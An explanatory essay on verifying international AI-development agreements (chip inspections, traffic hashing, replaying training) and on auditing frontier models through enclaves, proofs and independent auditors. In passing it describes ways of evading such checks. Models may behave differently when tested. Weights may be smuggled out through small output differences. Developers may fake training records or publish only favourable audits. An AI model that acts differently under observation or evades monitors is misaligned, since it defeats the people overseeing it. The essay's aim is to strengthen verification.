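An election authority can publish its encrypted ballots and let anyone check the total, but two rival states that agreed to limit their AI development could not publish the evidence from their data centres, because it would include trade secrets and perhaps military ones. They would need verifiers who are allowed to see evidence that is kept from the public. Most proposals for such agreements focus on compute, the processing power that AI runs on. Training a leading model uses thousands of specialised chips for months, and chips are easier to count than ideas or code.

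Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four checks:

1. The declared chips did the work that the prover says they did.
2. That work obeyed the rules.
3. The declared chips did no other large job.
4. The prover has no large stock of chips that it didn't declare.

A cheater has to defeat only one of these checks and will choose the easiest. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching misuse of declared chips but only a 50% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the agreement has roughly a 50% chance of catching a cheater.

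### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them to break a rule. By the same formula as for altered ballots, inspecting 300 chips at random gives a 95% chance of exposing the violation, provided that inspectors recognise every offending chip they examine. If they recognise only half, they need to inspect about 600.

The total number of chips matters more here than the number of voters does in an election, where 600 verifiers can protect a 1% margin in either a city or a country. A training run needs a certain number of chips however many the state owns, so those chips are a smaller share of a larger stock and harder to find by sampling. If the state hides the same 1,000 chips among 10 million, inspectors have to examine about 30,000.

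One team that examines 300 chips is as likely to find the violation as ten honest teams that examine 30 each. But a government that trusts only one of the ten teams can rely on only 30 inspections, which have a 26% chance of finding the violation. Each party that has to reach its own conclusion therefore needs its own full sample.

### Shavit's proposal

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) turned this idea into a scheme for catching forbidden training runs. A neural network is a huge set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's built-in software copies the weights in its memory at random moments and records a hash of each copy. The owner can't predict these moments, so it can't swap in harmless weights beforehand. The owner also has to keep a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate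 versions of the model.

Inspectors later pick chips at random from the owner's list. They check each chip's serial number, which shows that the owner hasn't secretly sold it, then read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. The owner must produce a transcript that accounts for every hash. Shavit wants physical inspections because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its attestation, and most ways of doing so leave visible damage. An owner who doesn't want inspectors in its data centre can send the chips to a neutral site.

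To calculate the number of inspections, let H be the number of arithmetic operations in the run, a the number that one chip can do in a day, T the length of the run in days, and C the number of chips on the list. The run occupies at least H/(aT) chips. If each chip saves f copies a day on average, the chance that it saves at least one in T days is 1 − e^(−fT). A chip drawn at random therefore holds incriminating evidence with probability

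x = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT))

and s inspections catch the run with probability 1 − (1 − x)^s. With one copy every ten days and a 30-day run, 95% of the chips involved hold evidence. Stretching the run over more months hardly helps the cheater, because inspectors then have more chances to draw each chip.

Shavit applied this to a run of 10^25 operations in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's then-new H100. A 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors doing 1,000 each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the legal limit, because a copy saved before a run passes the limit isn't evidence of a violation.

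The world now has more chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million from the research group Epoch AI. It also compares draft agreements, whose strict limits on a training run range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. With 20.2 million chips and Shavit's other assumptions, the formula gives these numbers.

| Operations in the run | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
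|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 4.6 million | 4,600 |
| 10^25 | 463,000 | 463 |
| 10^26 | 46,000 | 46 |
| 10^27 | 4,600 | 5 |

Lowering the limit tenfold requires ten times as many inspectors, because a smaller run occupies fewer chips. The estimated numbers of inspectors are probably too high for today's chips, because many are slower than Shavit assumed and none runs at full speed all the time. A run therefore occupies more chips than the formula gives and is easier to find.

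The table's figures also depend on inspectors sampling from all the world's chips as a single pool. If a government ordered ten companies to lend a few chips each to a secret run, inspectors who audited only one company would have little chance of picking a chip used in it. Shavit proposes sampling from every company at once, which is practical only for the largest runs.

### From sampling chips to sampling records

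Shavit's scheme relies on security features in the chips, which later researchers have trusted less. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's chip security features. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing just four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Many chips that companies bought before any agreement may also lack these features.

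Newer proposals therefore depend more on people and on separate devices. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors could start by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to show whether any leave. This requires permission to enter but no new technology. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a stricter regime in which every chip sits in a monitored building and the owner switches off any chip whose work nobody can verify.

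*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes sampling records of a data centre's traffic instead of chips. A device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would hash everything that passes and send only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier could later pick some hashes at random and require the prover to send the matching data to a secure facility. If the prover has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random picks have a 96% chance of including a false one, however much traffic there was.

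Checking 3,200 records is far less work than visiting hundreds of thousands of chips, so the number of samples would no longer be much of an obstacle. But the two methods expose different things. The cable device makes it hard to carry the results of secret work out of the building, but it doesn't directly stop anyone from doing the work inside. Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but still have to build and test it.

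### Chips that nobody declared

No sample can include a chip that isn't on the list. If a state declares 100,000 chips, uses them honestly and keeps another 10,000 in a concealed building, inspectors could examine every declared chip and find nothing wrong. 10,000 H100s would complete 10^25 operations in under 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the others but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which it compiled from public records and satellite images, covers buildings that hold only 15% of the chips.

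Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a building of that size. In one test, a program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hotel's or a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

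Electricity records have similar limits. Many factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw 10 megawatts around the clock, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state is actively hiding it, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

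By comparison, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets a very ambitious timetable. Authorities would have to locate every cluster of more than 1,000 H100s by day 10 and every cluster of more than 100 by day 100. They would use interviews, supply records and inspections as well as power data. These methods could work where owners cooperate, but nothing in the satellite evidence suggests that they would succeed at this scale against a government hiding its own project.

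Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, and three companies make the fast memory they need, so inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared site. That would stop the hidden stock from growing but would not find chips that are already missing. Inspectors also can't safely ignore small sites, because several of them can increasingly work together on one training run.

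Adding verifiers who sample from the same list doesn't help with any of this, but a verifier with another source of information, such as an engineer who helped install the hidden chips, helps a great deal.

### Repeating a random part of the work

For declared chips, the verifier also has to check the prover's account of what they did. Repeating a whole training run would take as many chips as the original, so Baker and colleagues propose repeating random segments. The prover saves a version of the model's weights at regular intervals during training and gives the verifier a hash of each. The verifier picks a saved version at random, loads it on a separate set of computers, repeats the declared training steps and compares the result with the next saved version. For a model already in use, the verifier reruns a random selection of users' requests.

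Repeating a sample of segments works well against a prover who has falsified much of the record, but badly against one who splices two training runs together, because only the join is false. If the record has 10,000 segments and one false join, repeating 300 segments chosen at random will find the join 3% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore also want every segment to undergo tests that take little compute, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights. A prover might also write a program that appears to train the model but actually copies in weights prepared earlier. Researchers have tested some defences against such tricks in a few experiments, but there may be tricks that nobody has thought of.

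Honest repetitions of a computation don't always match exactly, since chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a prover can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a model's output could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token (a word or part of one). A cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a large model in under three days. They recommend making the computation exactly repeatable, and note that the Chinese company DeepSeek released software for this in 2026 that seems to slow the computation only slightly.

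Even a perfect repetition of the declared work shows only that the chips could have done it, not that they did nothing else. To check for other work, the verifier adds up the chip-hours the declared jobs needed and compares the total with the hours available. Power meters can help, but the share of a chip's capacity a job uses varies from less than 1% to about 90%. A prover can exaggerate how long an honest job took and use the spare hours for a forbidden one. Baker and colleagues expect this kind of accounting to catch large violations but miss small ones.

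The computers that repeat the work will hold the prover's most valuable secrets, so neither state would let the other run them alone. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies and guards the machines so that the prover can't rig the test. The prover controls the room around them and everything that leaves it, perhaps only a pass or a fail, so that the verifier can't steal the model. Scher and Thiergart call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order".

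### Are six layers six verifiers?

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually have six "largely independent" ways to verify an agreement, which they call layers. Each layer could in principle cover all four checks by itself. The table shows who would run each layer and what could make it fail along with other layers.

| Layer | Who runs it | What it shares with other layers |
|---|---|---|
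| Security features in the AI chips | The prover's own chips, which send signed reports to the verifier | Hardware and software that both sides have to trust |
| Network taps on cables between chips | The verifier, with devices that both sides have examined | The same, plus the computers that analyse the data |
| Sensors, such as power meters | The verifier, with devices that both sides have examined | The same computers, and access to the same buildings |
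| Whistleblower programmes | The verifier, relying on staff who come forward | The prover's staff |
| Interviews | The verifier's interviewers | The prover's staff |
| National intelligence | Each state's own agencies | The prover's staff, in part |

Machines and people can fail independently as verifiers. A flaw in a chip doesn't prevent an engineer from talking, and a loyal engineer can't change what a power meter has recorded. The two groups also strengthen each other. To install a hidden weakness in its chips, a state has to involve designers and factory staff, any of whom might report it.

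Layers within the same group share more weaknesses. Trusted computers would analyse data from both the taps and the sensors, so faulty analysis software could mislead the verifier about both. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if the prover gives the secret work to a few loyal people and watches them closely. Intelligence agencies depend less on the staff because they can also intercept messages and break into computers. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, which is many people to keep quiet. But AI is taking over more of this work, so a future project may need far fewer people.

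The claim of independence is weakest for hidden data centres. Nobody can attach a tap or a meter to an undiscovered building. Baker and colleagues cover this check by tracking chips from the factory, or by making chips and servers that block unauthorised work. Neither method would necessarily stop a state that already has unrecorded older chips, so the verifier would depend on informants, spies and satellites.

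The six layers are therefore closer to two independent groups, and perhaps to one when the target is a hidden stock of old chips. Nobody has measured how often the layers would fail together, so we can't calculate an effective number of verifiers from them. The layers are also methods rather than verifiers, so if one ministry runs all six, one minister can suppress everything they find. Most of the technical parts don't exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to get around them until researchers have made substantial progress.

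### Rivals, an international body or third countries

Both arrangements have nuclear precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's weapons directly, while the IAEA checks many countries as an outside body.

A rival state is the most motivated verifier. It also has intelligence agencies, whose work depends less on the other side's cooperation than any other layer of verification. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* makes a similar distinction between methods that need little or no access to the suspected state, methods that need its approval, and methods that depend on rules about hardware. An international inspectorate would rely mostly on methods that need the state's approval. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself.

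A rival's inspectors may try to steal secrets or sabotage equipment, and the rival may gain from a false accusation. Provers may more readily trust an outside body to act in good faith, but such a body would take longer to set up. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the nuclear agency's methods one by one to see which could guide an AI inspectorate.

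In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests a technical body staffed by people from certain member states. An official from a researcher's own country could sit in on the researcher's interview to prevent misconduct, and an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. These safeguards make a state more willing to accept inspectors, but they don't ensure that anyone will send them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

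### How two rivals can accept one device

Suppose state A builds a network tap for a data centre in state B. B worries that it contains a transmitter, and A worries that B will tamper with it. To address B's worry, A could build and seal 20 identical copies. The two states would then choose one at random to install, and B's engineers would take the other 19 apart. A single rigged copy would have a 1 in 20 chance of being installed, and if A had rigged two, B's engineers would open at least one of them.

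The Benaloh challenge relies on the same principle that A must finish every copy before it learns which one B will install. Seals and later inspections would deal with A's worry about tampering.

Neither state would let the other pick the copy, but they can pick one at random together. Each chooses a secret number and sends the other a hash of it. They then reveal the numbers and combine them to pick the copy. Neither can change its number after seeing the other's, so the choice is random as long as at least one of them chose randomly. Cankaya and colleagues use this kind of joint coin flip inside their cable device.

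Drawing lots protects a large installation less well. Suppose A builds 1,300 taps, and B installs 1,000 and dismantles the other 300. If A has rigged 13 taps, B has a 97% chance of dismantling at least one of them. If A has rigged only one, the chance is 23%, and one may be enough for espionage.

The method also fails if B's engineers can't recognise a rigged chip when they open it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ways to confirm that a factory made a chip as designed and found that no single technique gives enough protection. Baker and colleagues would therefore combine dismantling with simple, published designs and joint supervision of the factory.

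Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the problem by having each state supply its own processor, so that there is none both states have to trust. A passive glass splitter copies the light signal so that the other state can watch. The verifier's processor sends out the hashes, and the prover uses its copy of the signal to confirm that nothing else is leaving. The verifier watches the prover's parts in the same way. Both states still need to be sure that the building has no other connection to the outside, such as a hidden radio or a signal sent through the power line.

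The nuclear precedents that these proposals cite show that rivals have accepted each other's checks, including random inspections, but not that they have chosen a device by lot from several copies. Shavit mentions that Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random under the START treaties, in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Baker and colleagues point to the IAEA's tamper-evident cameras and to the escorts who accompany nuclear inspectors.

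### What the citizens of each state could learn

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. The rules would be credible only to the two governments, because a citizen of either state can't repeat a calculation on data she isn't allowed to see. Even if the governments published the hashes, she couldn't tell whether they represented permitted work. Whistleblowers would also report in private.

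The governments could show her how the verifiers worked by publishing the design of their devices, the rules for drawing samples, and how many chips each team asked to inspect and how many it was allowed to inspect. Many refusals would be a warning she could understand without technical training. But Baker and colleagues note that openness can also help cheaters, and suggest keeping some tests secret.

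She has to judge the rest by the verifiers' motives. Her own government's team has good reason to look hard for cheating by the other state. The rival's team is the better witness on whether her own state cheated, just as a losing party's engineer is the better witness after an election.

Either government might ignore a small violation to save the agreement or exaggerate one to escape it, and two governments that are both cheating might agree to keep quiet. A report from a third body would help voters, as long as neither government can edit it. If each group of voters needs a verifier it believes, the national team should also include an expert chosen by the opposition.

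### Three verifiers for two states

No source establishes how many verifiers an agreement between two states would need. Baker and colleagues leave open which organisations should do the checking, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't model how the United States and China would check each other. What follows is an inference from the arguments above.

To detect violations, the agreement needs two verifiers, one from each state, each inspecting the other state's chips. Each government then relies on its own people. A second team from the same government would add little if it used the same list and equipment.

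To settle disputes, it needs a third. If A accuses B and B denies it, other countries and many citizens can't tell who is lying, any more than a poll worker can tell whether a voter really touched another name. A body staffed from third countries, which sees the same evidence and analyses it with its own tools, can support one side or the other. The reasoning therefore supports three verifiers, on these assumptions:

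- Each verifier draws its own sample, and the prover can't predict or refuse the choice.
- Each uses analysis software and equipment that the other two didn't supply.
- Each has evidence from people as well as from machines.
- The third body can publish its conclusions without either state's permission.
- The list of chips is nearly complete, or intelligence agencies can find large hidden sites.

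If the third body only repeats one state's analysis, the agreement has just two independent verifiers. The third body also needs to carry out enough inspections to reach its own conclusion. In the example with 1,000 offending chips among 100,000, inspecting a sample of 100 would reveal the violation only 63% of the time.

The assumption about hidden sites is the most doubtful. If a state can conceal 10,000 chips, three verifiers who inspect only declared chips can agree and all be wrong. A fourth would be worth adding only if it had a way to find the hidden chips.

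## How many auditors AI models would need, and who they must be

Finding out whether a state's AI models are safe takes a model audit, since counting the chips they run on doesn't show this. In an audit, a verifier sees material that the company keeps from the public and judges whether its claims about its AI are true. The argument for a few random checks only partly applies to these audits. An election produces thousands of separate ballots, each either right or wrong, and a cheater has to alter many to win. A model is a single object, and two competent auditors may disagree about whether something it does is a fault.

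Auditors can still draw test prompts at random. If a model gives dangerous help in reply to 1% of prompts of some kind, 300 random prompts of that kind have a 95% chance of exposing it. But a dangerous fault can be rare, since models have no equivalent of an election's margin of victory. If one prompt in a million triggers a fault, auditors would need about 3 million random prompts for the same chance of finding it. Users who sent a billion such prompts a day would meet it 1,000 times. Attackers also search for prompts that work rather than choosing them at random, so one auditor who knows how to break a model's safeguards may find more faults than a thousand volunteers typing ordinary questions.

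The model may also behave differently when someone is testing it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) compares this danger to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software changed how cars behaved during emissions tests.

### What a proof can settle about a model

Cryptography can settle the narrower question of whether a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove this without revealing the model's weights. The auditor first fixes how to score the model and which scores would pass. The company then publishes a commitment to its weights, which keeps them secret but prevents the company from swapping them later. The auditor chooses the test questions only after this commitment is published. The company runs the model on them and produces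 a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights earn the stated score. As in a Benaloh challenge, the prover has to commit before it learns what the check will be. Otherwise the company could train the model on the questions.

Liang and colleagues estimate that, for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens (less than a page), the proof takes 131 seconds to produce and under half a second to check. They added up separate timings of the model's main components on artificial data. Proving a thousand such texts one after another on the same hardware would take about 36 hours. The leading models are much larger, and their owners usually keep the architecture secret, but this method makes it public. Proving how a company trained its model is even harder. An earlier system needed about 15 minutes for each training step of a network with only 10 million weights.

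The proof also doesn't show whether the company saw the questions before the commitment. A dishonest auditor could have leaked them, and nobody who checked the proof afterwards could tell. If several auditors each supplied some of the questions, one honest auditor would be enough to include some that the company hadn't seen.

A cheaper method relies on attestation by a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory stays encrypted even from the computer's owner. The company loads its model into the enclave, and the auditor loads the test. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the result to that model and test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that used a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. In its design, the enclave publishes the statement in a public log, and a user can later get a signed assurance that the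 model answering her is the one that was tested. The prototype's enclave ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave. Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, which slow the work only slightly.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used such a chip for what they believe is the first test of its kind on a leading company's proprietary model. AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with unpublished prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The enclave kept the prompts hidden from Google and the model's weights hidden from AVERI. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. In a trial two years earlier, the British institute and Anthropic had used GPT-2, a model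 from 2019, and five rows of test data.

In principle, anyone can check an enclave's software for everyone else. If the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, one honest person who rebuilds it and gets a different result can expose a substitution. Nobody could check all of Google's enclave this way, because some of the company's code stayed secret and outsiders couldn't exactly rebuild the operating system. Google's own service also checked the attestation. AVERI knew about the secret code and accepted it. Much of the equipment for checking the test therefore depended on Google, even though the prompts were independent of the company.

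Even a perfect attestation covers only the tests that the company chooses to publish. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that a developer could run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a test with randomly chosen questions, a company that runs ten such tests has an 89% chance of at least one pass. Customers and regulators therefore have to specify the test themselves, and auditors should register each test publicly before they run it.

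A model in use produces millions of separate replies, and random sampling works for them as it does for ballots. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system that proves the correctness of a random sample of replies and records the rest in a chain of hashes. A few hundred such proofs would probably expose a company that answered even 1% of requests with a different model from the one the auditors tested.

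### Whether it was the right test

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, gives examples in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) of tests that may measure the wrong thing. Questions about dangerous microbes may reveal general knowledge of microbiology instead of an ability to help build a weapon. Hacking exercises may measure skill at puzzles. Other tests assume that all users are equally expert. A cryptographic proof would not expose these mistakes, because the score would be genuine. Scaramuzza and colleagues accordingly treat proofs as evidence for an auditor, who weighs them against the law and reaches the verdict.

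An audit can also examine the wrong thing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a developer has many models, including internal ones with fewer safeguards than the public product. An auditor who correctly reports that the best-known model is safe may still mislead people about the company. Changing a filter or giving the model a new tool can also make an accurate report out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company: its models, its computers, and how its staff make safety decisions.

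A mistake in a test affects every auditor who runs it, so an extra auditor adds the most if she would choose a different test or ask to see a different model.

### Who checks the leading models

Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of the leading models at the end of 2025. Many worked for governments. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart had far less. Among the non-profits, METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. Commercial firms such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break models' safeguards.

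Most evaluators had the same access as any customer, so they could send prompts and read the replies. A few could test models before release, and some government institutes had also seen internal documents and the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Hardly any outsiders could examine a model's weights.

AI companies decide whether to let outsiders test their models, whom to invite and on what terms. The contracts are usually confidential, and some companies' reports don't name the evaluators. Philanthropists and the AI companies themselves fund the evaluators. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a company needs its permission to test the next model, and so has a reason not to offend it.

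OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's systems. A competitor has the skill to find faults and a motive to look for them, much like an engineer working for the losing party in an election. But it could also profit from secrets it learned, so companies are unlikely to offer each other the deepest access.

The Frontier Model Forum presents outside assessment as a complement to internal testing, to be used "where appropriate". Developers decide when to bring in assessors, and how deep the assessment goes, based on what they expect to be most useful. The forum justifies this caution by arguing that internal teams know their systems best, that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work, and that exactly repeating a company's tests may be expensive or reveal its secrets.

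The forum distinguishes three uses of outsiders, who can confirm the developer's own tests, run different tests, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. The third is useful but isn't verification, because a specialist who designs the company's tests isn't checking its claims. When outsiders do check claims, the company's control over when and how closely they look is a weakness, because the argument for a few verifiers requires that the company can't predict the checks.

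### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much auditors must take on trust. In their table of AI Assurance Levels, "black-box" access means sending prompts and reading replies, and "white-box" access includes the weights and the model's inner workings.

| Level | What the auditors get | What can still escape them | Who audits | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
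| 1, limited | A few weeks or months with one system, mostly black-box | Dangerous abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment | One organisation or small team | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months with one or more systems, some internal data, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs | Accredited organisations, with specialists where needed | $1 million or more |
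| 3, high | Years of white-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several accredited auditors | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware, software and staff, with short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several separately chosen teams that share no tools or suppliers, probably with government help | Several million dollars a year |

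They recommend level 1 for every developer of leading models and level 2, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered level 1 feasible immediately and expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if investment came quickly, but stressed that this was uncertain.

This scheme requires more auditors the more the company is suspected of lying. One competent team can find honest mistakes and careless work. Level 3 requires several auditors and assumes that at least one is honest and competent, which is close to the condition for a universal check. But members of the public can't repeat the audit of a secret model, so the honest auditor needs the right to publish her disagreement. Otherwise, her colleagues could outvote her or the company could silence her.

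The higher levels require skills in biology, computer security and corporate governance as well as machine learning, and few organisations have them all. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia in which a lead auditor hires specialists and is responsible for the whole audit. Without a lead, each specialist might assume that another had covered a problem that falls between their fields, as the teams of AI agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment seem to have done. For most purposes, a consortium of six firms still counts as roughly one verifier, because it examines each part of the model only once.

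The paper also proposes rules to keep auditors independent:

- Lead auditors own no direct stake in the company, and everyone else discloses theirs.
- People who move between an AI company and an auditing firm wait before working on that company's audits.
- No auditor depends on one client for much of its income. In other industries the warning line is often 10% or 15% of annual fees.
- Payment never depends on the result, and standard contracts make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor.
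- An oversight body accredits auditors, inspects their work and can withdraw their credentials.

These rules are stricter than most current practice, but at levels 1 and 2 they would still let a company choose and pay its auditor. Brundage and colleagues consider this arrangement dangerous and wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. They mention payment by insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy, but don't choose between them. Insurers are a promising candidate because they want accurate estimates of the risk of accidents they would have to pay for, but they have less reason to care about harm that their policies exclude.

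Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, so they stand to gain from a larger market for audits. But the proposed rules would limit how those organisations earn money, which makes the recommendations more credible.

### Licences and evaluators inside laboratories

In autumn 2026, the choice of evaluators became a dispute about legislation. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The leaked bill would also have overridden some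 state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough".

Licensing would exclude incompetent evaluators and let the regulator penalise dishonest ones. Without it, a company could hire anyone willing to approve its model. But there were so few qualified people at the end of 2025 that a demanding licence might have left only two or three organisations able to work. Whoever grants licences can also refuse them to critics. The accreditation scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing* is a compromise. It would have several tiers and specialities, and would let unaccredited people do limited technical work under someone accredited.

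In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. An evaluator who works inside a laboratory could learn about models that the company hasn't announced, which a visitor with access to one product would miss. American regulators already place inspectors in nuclear power plants and the largest banks. But evaluators who see the same colleagues every day may come to share their assumptions. Rotating them would reduce this risk but also spread the company's secrets among more people.

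Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calling the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The cost of auditing gives this objection some force. Half a million dollars is a minor expense for a company that spends billions but could stop a start-up from releasing a product, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Limiting the more expensive audits to the most capable models would answer much of the objection, but the companies under audit could still write the rules for choosing their auditors.

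### One auditor, several competitors or a draw

There are three basic ways to assign audits. A single strong body, such as a government institute, could audit every company. Several auditors could compete for companies' business. Or an oversight body could pick an auditor at random from a list of qualified ones.

| | One strong auditor | Competing auditors | Auditors drawn by lot |
|---|---|---|---|
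| Capture | A company or government needs to win over only one body | Lenient auditors attract clients | A company can't choose, but could court everyone on a short list |
| Shared blind spots | Nobody contradicts its mistakes | Still one opinion per model, unless a second auditor looks | The same, though a later draw may bring fresh eyes |
| Leaks of secrets | The fewest people know them | More people learn them if the company switches | More people learn them with each new draw |
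| Cost | No duplicated work | Competition lowers prices, and perhaps quality | Each new auditor has to learn how the company works |

The chance of finding a fault can depend heavily on how the auditor is chosen. Suppose four firms have a 50%, 60%, 80% and 90% chance of finding a certain fault. A company that wants to hide the fault hires the first firm, so the chance of finding it is 50%. Choosing one firm at random raises the average chance to 70%, and choosing two at random raises it to about 92% if their errors are independent.

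Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly when researchers assigned them at random, although the researchers changed other rules too. Many firms there could measure soot, but AI evaluators are fewer and more specialised. Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio, another non-profit, on biological risks, so a draw between them would decide which danger the audit covered. It would make more sense to choose the lead auditor by lot and let her hire the specialists, with a second draw for any speciality with more than one qualified team.

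The auditor should be drawn after the company has stated its claims and committed to the models it will submit. A company that knew beforehand who the auditor would be could prepare for her favourite tests.

More auditors per model would find more faults, but each one who sees the company's secrets might leak them. Suppose each auditor misses 30% of faults, including 10% that all auditors miss for the same reason. Each also has an independent 2% chance of leaking something important in a year, and each audit costs $1 million. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the benefits and risks grow.

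| Auditors | Faults that all of them miss | Chance of a leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | $1 million |
| 2 | 14% | 4% | $2 million |
| 3 | 11% | 6% | $3 million |
| 4 | 10% | 8% | $4 million |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | $10 million |

The second auditor halves the number of missed faults, and the third helps a little. Each auditor after that adds to the company's risk but catches almost no additional faults, unless their training and tools differ from those of the earlier auditors.

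Enclaves improve this trade-off, since an auditor who never sees the weights can't leak them, but they don't help with interviews or internal documents. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that people can rely on whichever manufacturer they trust. But a flaw in any one of the enclaves could then expose the model.

For detection, two auditors for each leading company would be reasonable. An oversight body draws a lead auditor to examine the whole company. A second team, from another organisation and with its own tests, repeats a random part of the work and looks for what the first left out. A third auditor would be worthwhile if it had information the others lacked, as a government institute with classified knowledge about weapons might. This is an inference from invented numbers and a few analogies. Planting known faults in models and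 counting how many each evaluator finds would give better numbers.

### AI agents as auditors

One response to the shortage of skilled people is to give the work to AI. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes an AI auditor that works inside an enclave and examines material too secret for any outsider to see. The outsider sends it questions, such as whether a program does what the company says. The auditor reads the files but can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". With four possible answers, each reply reveals at most two bits, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits, far too few to reconstruct a model's weights.

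Rowstron's method covers questions that zero-knowledge proofs can't easily handle. He tried it on the published code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret and asking whether it implemented what the paper described. When he paired each paper's code with the wrong paper, the auditor rejected all 21 pairs. With the right papers, it gave a few unexpected answers that seemed correct when he checked the code himself.

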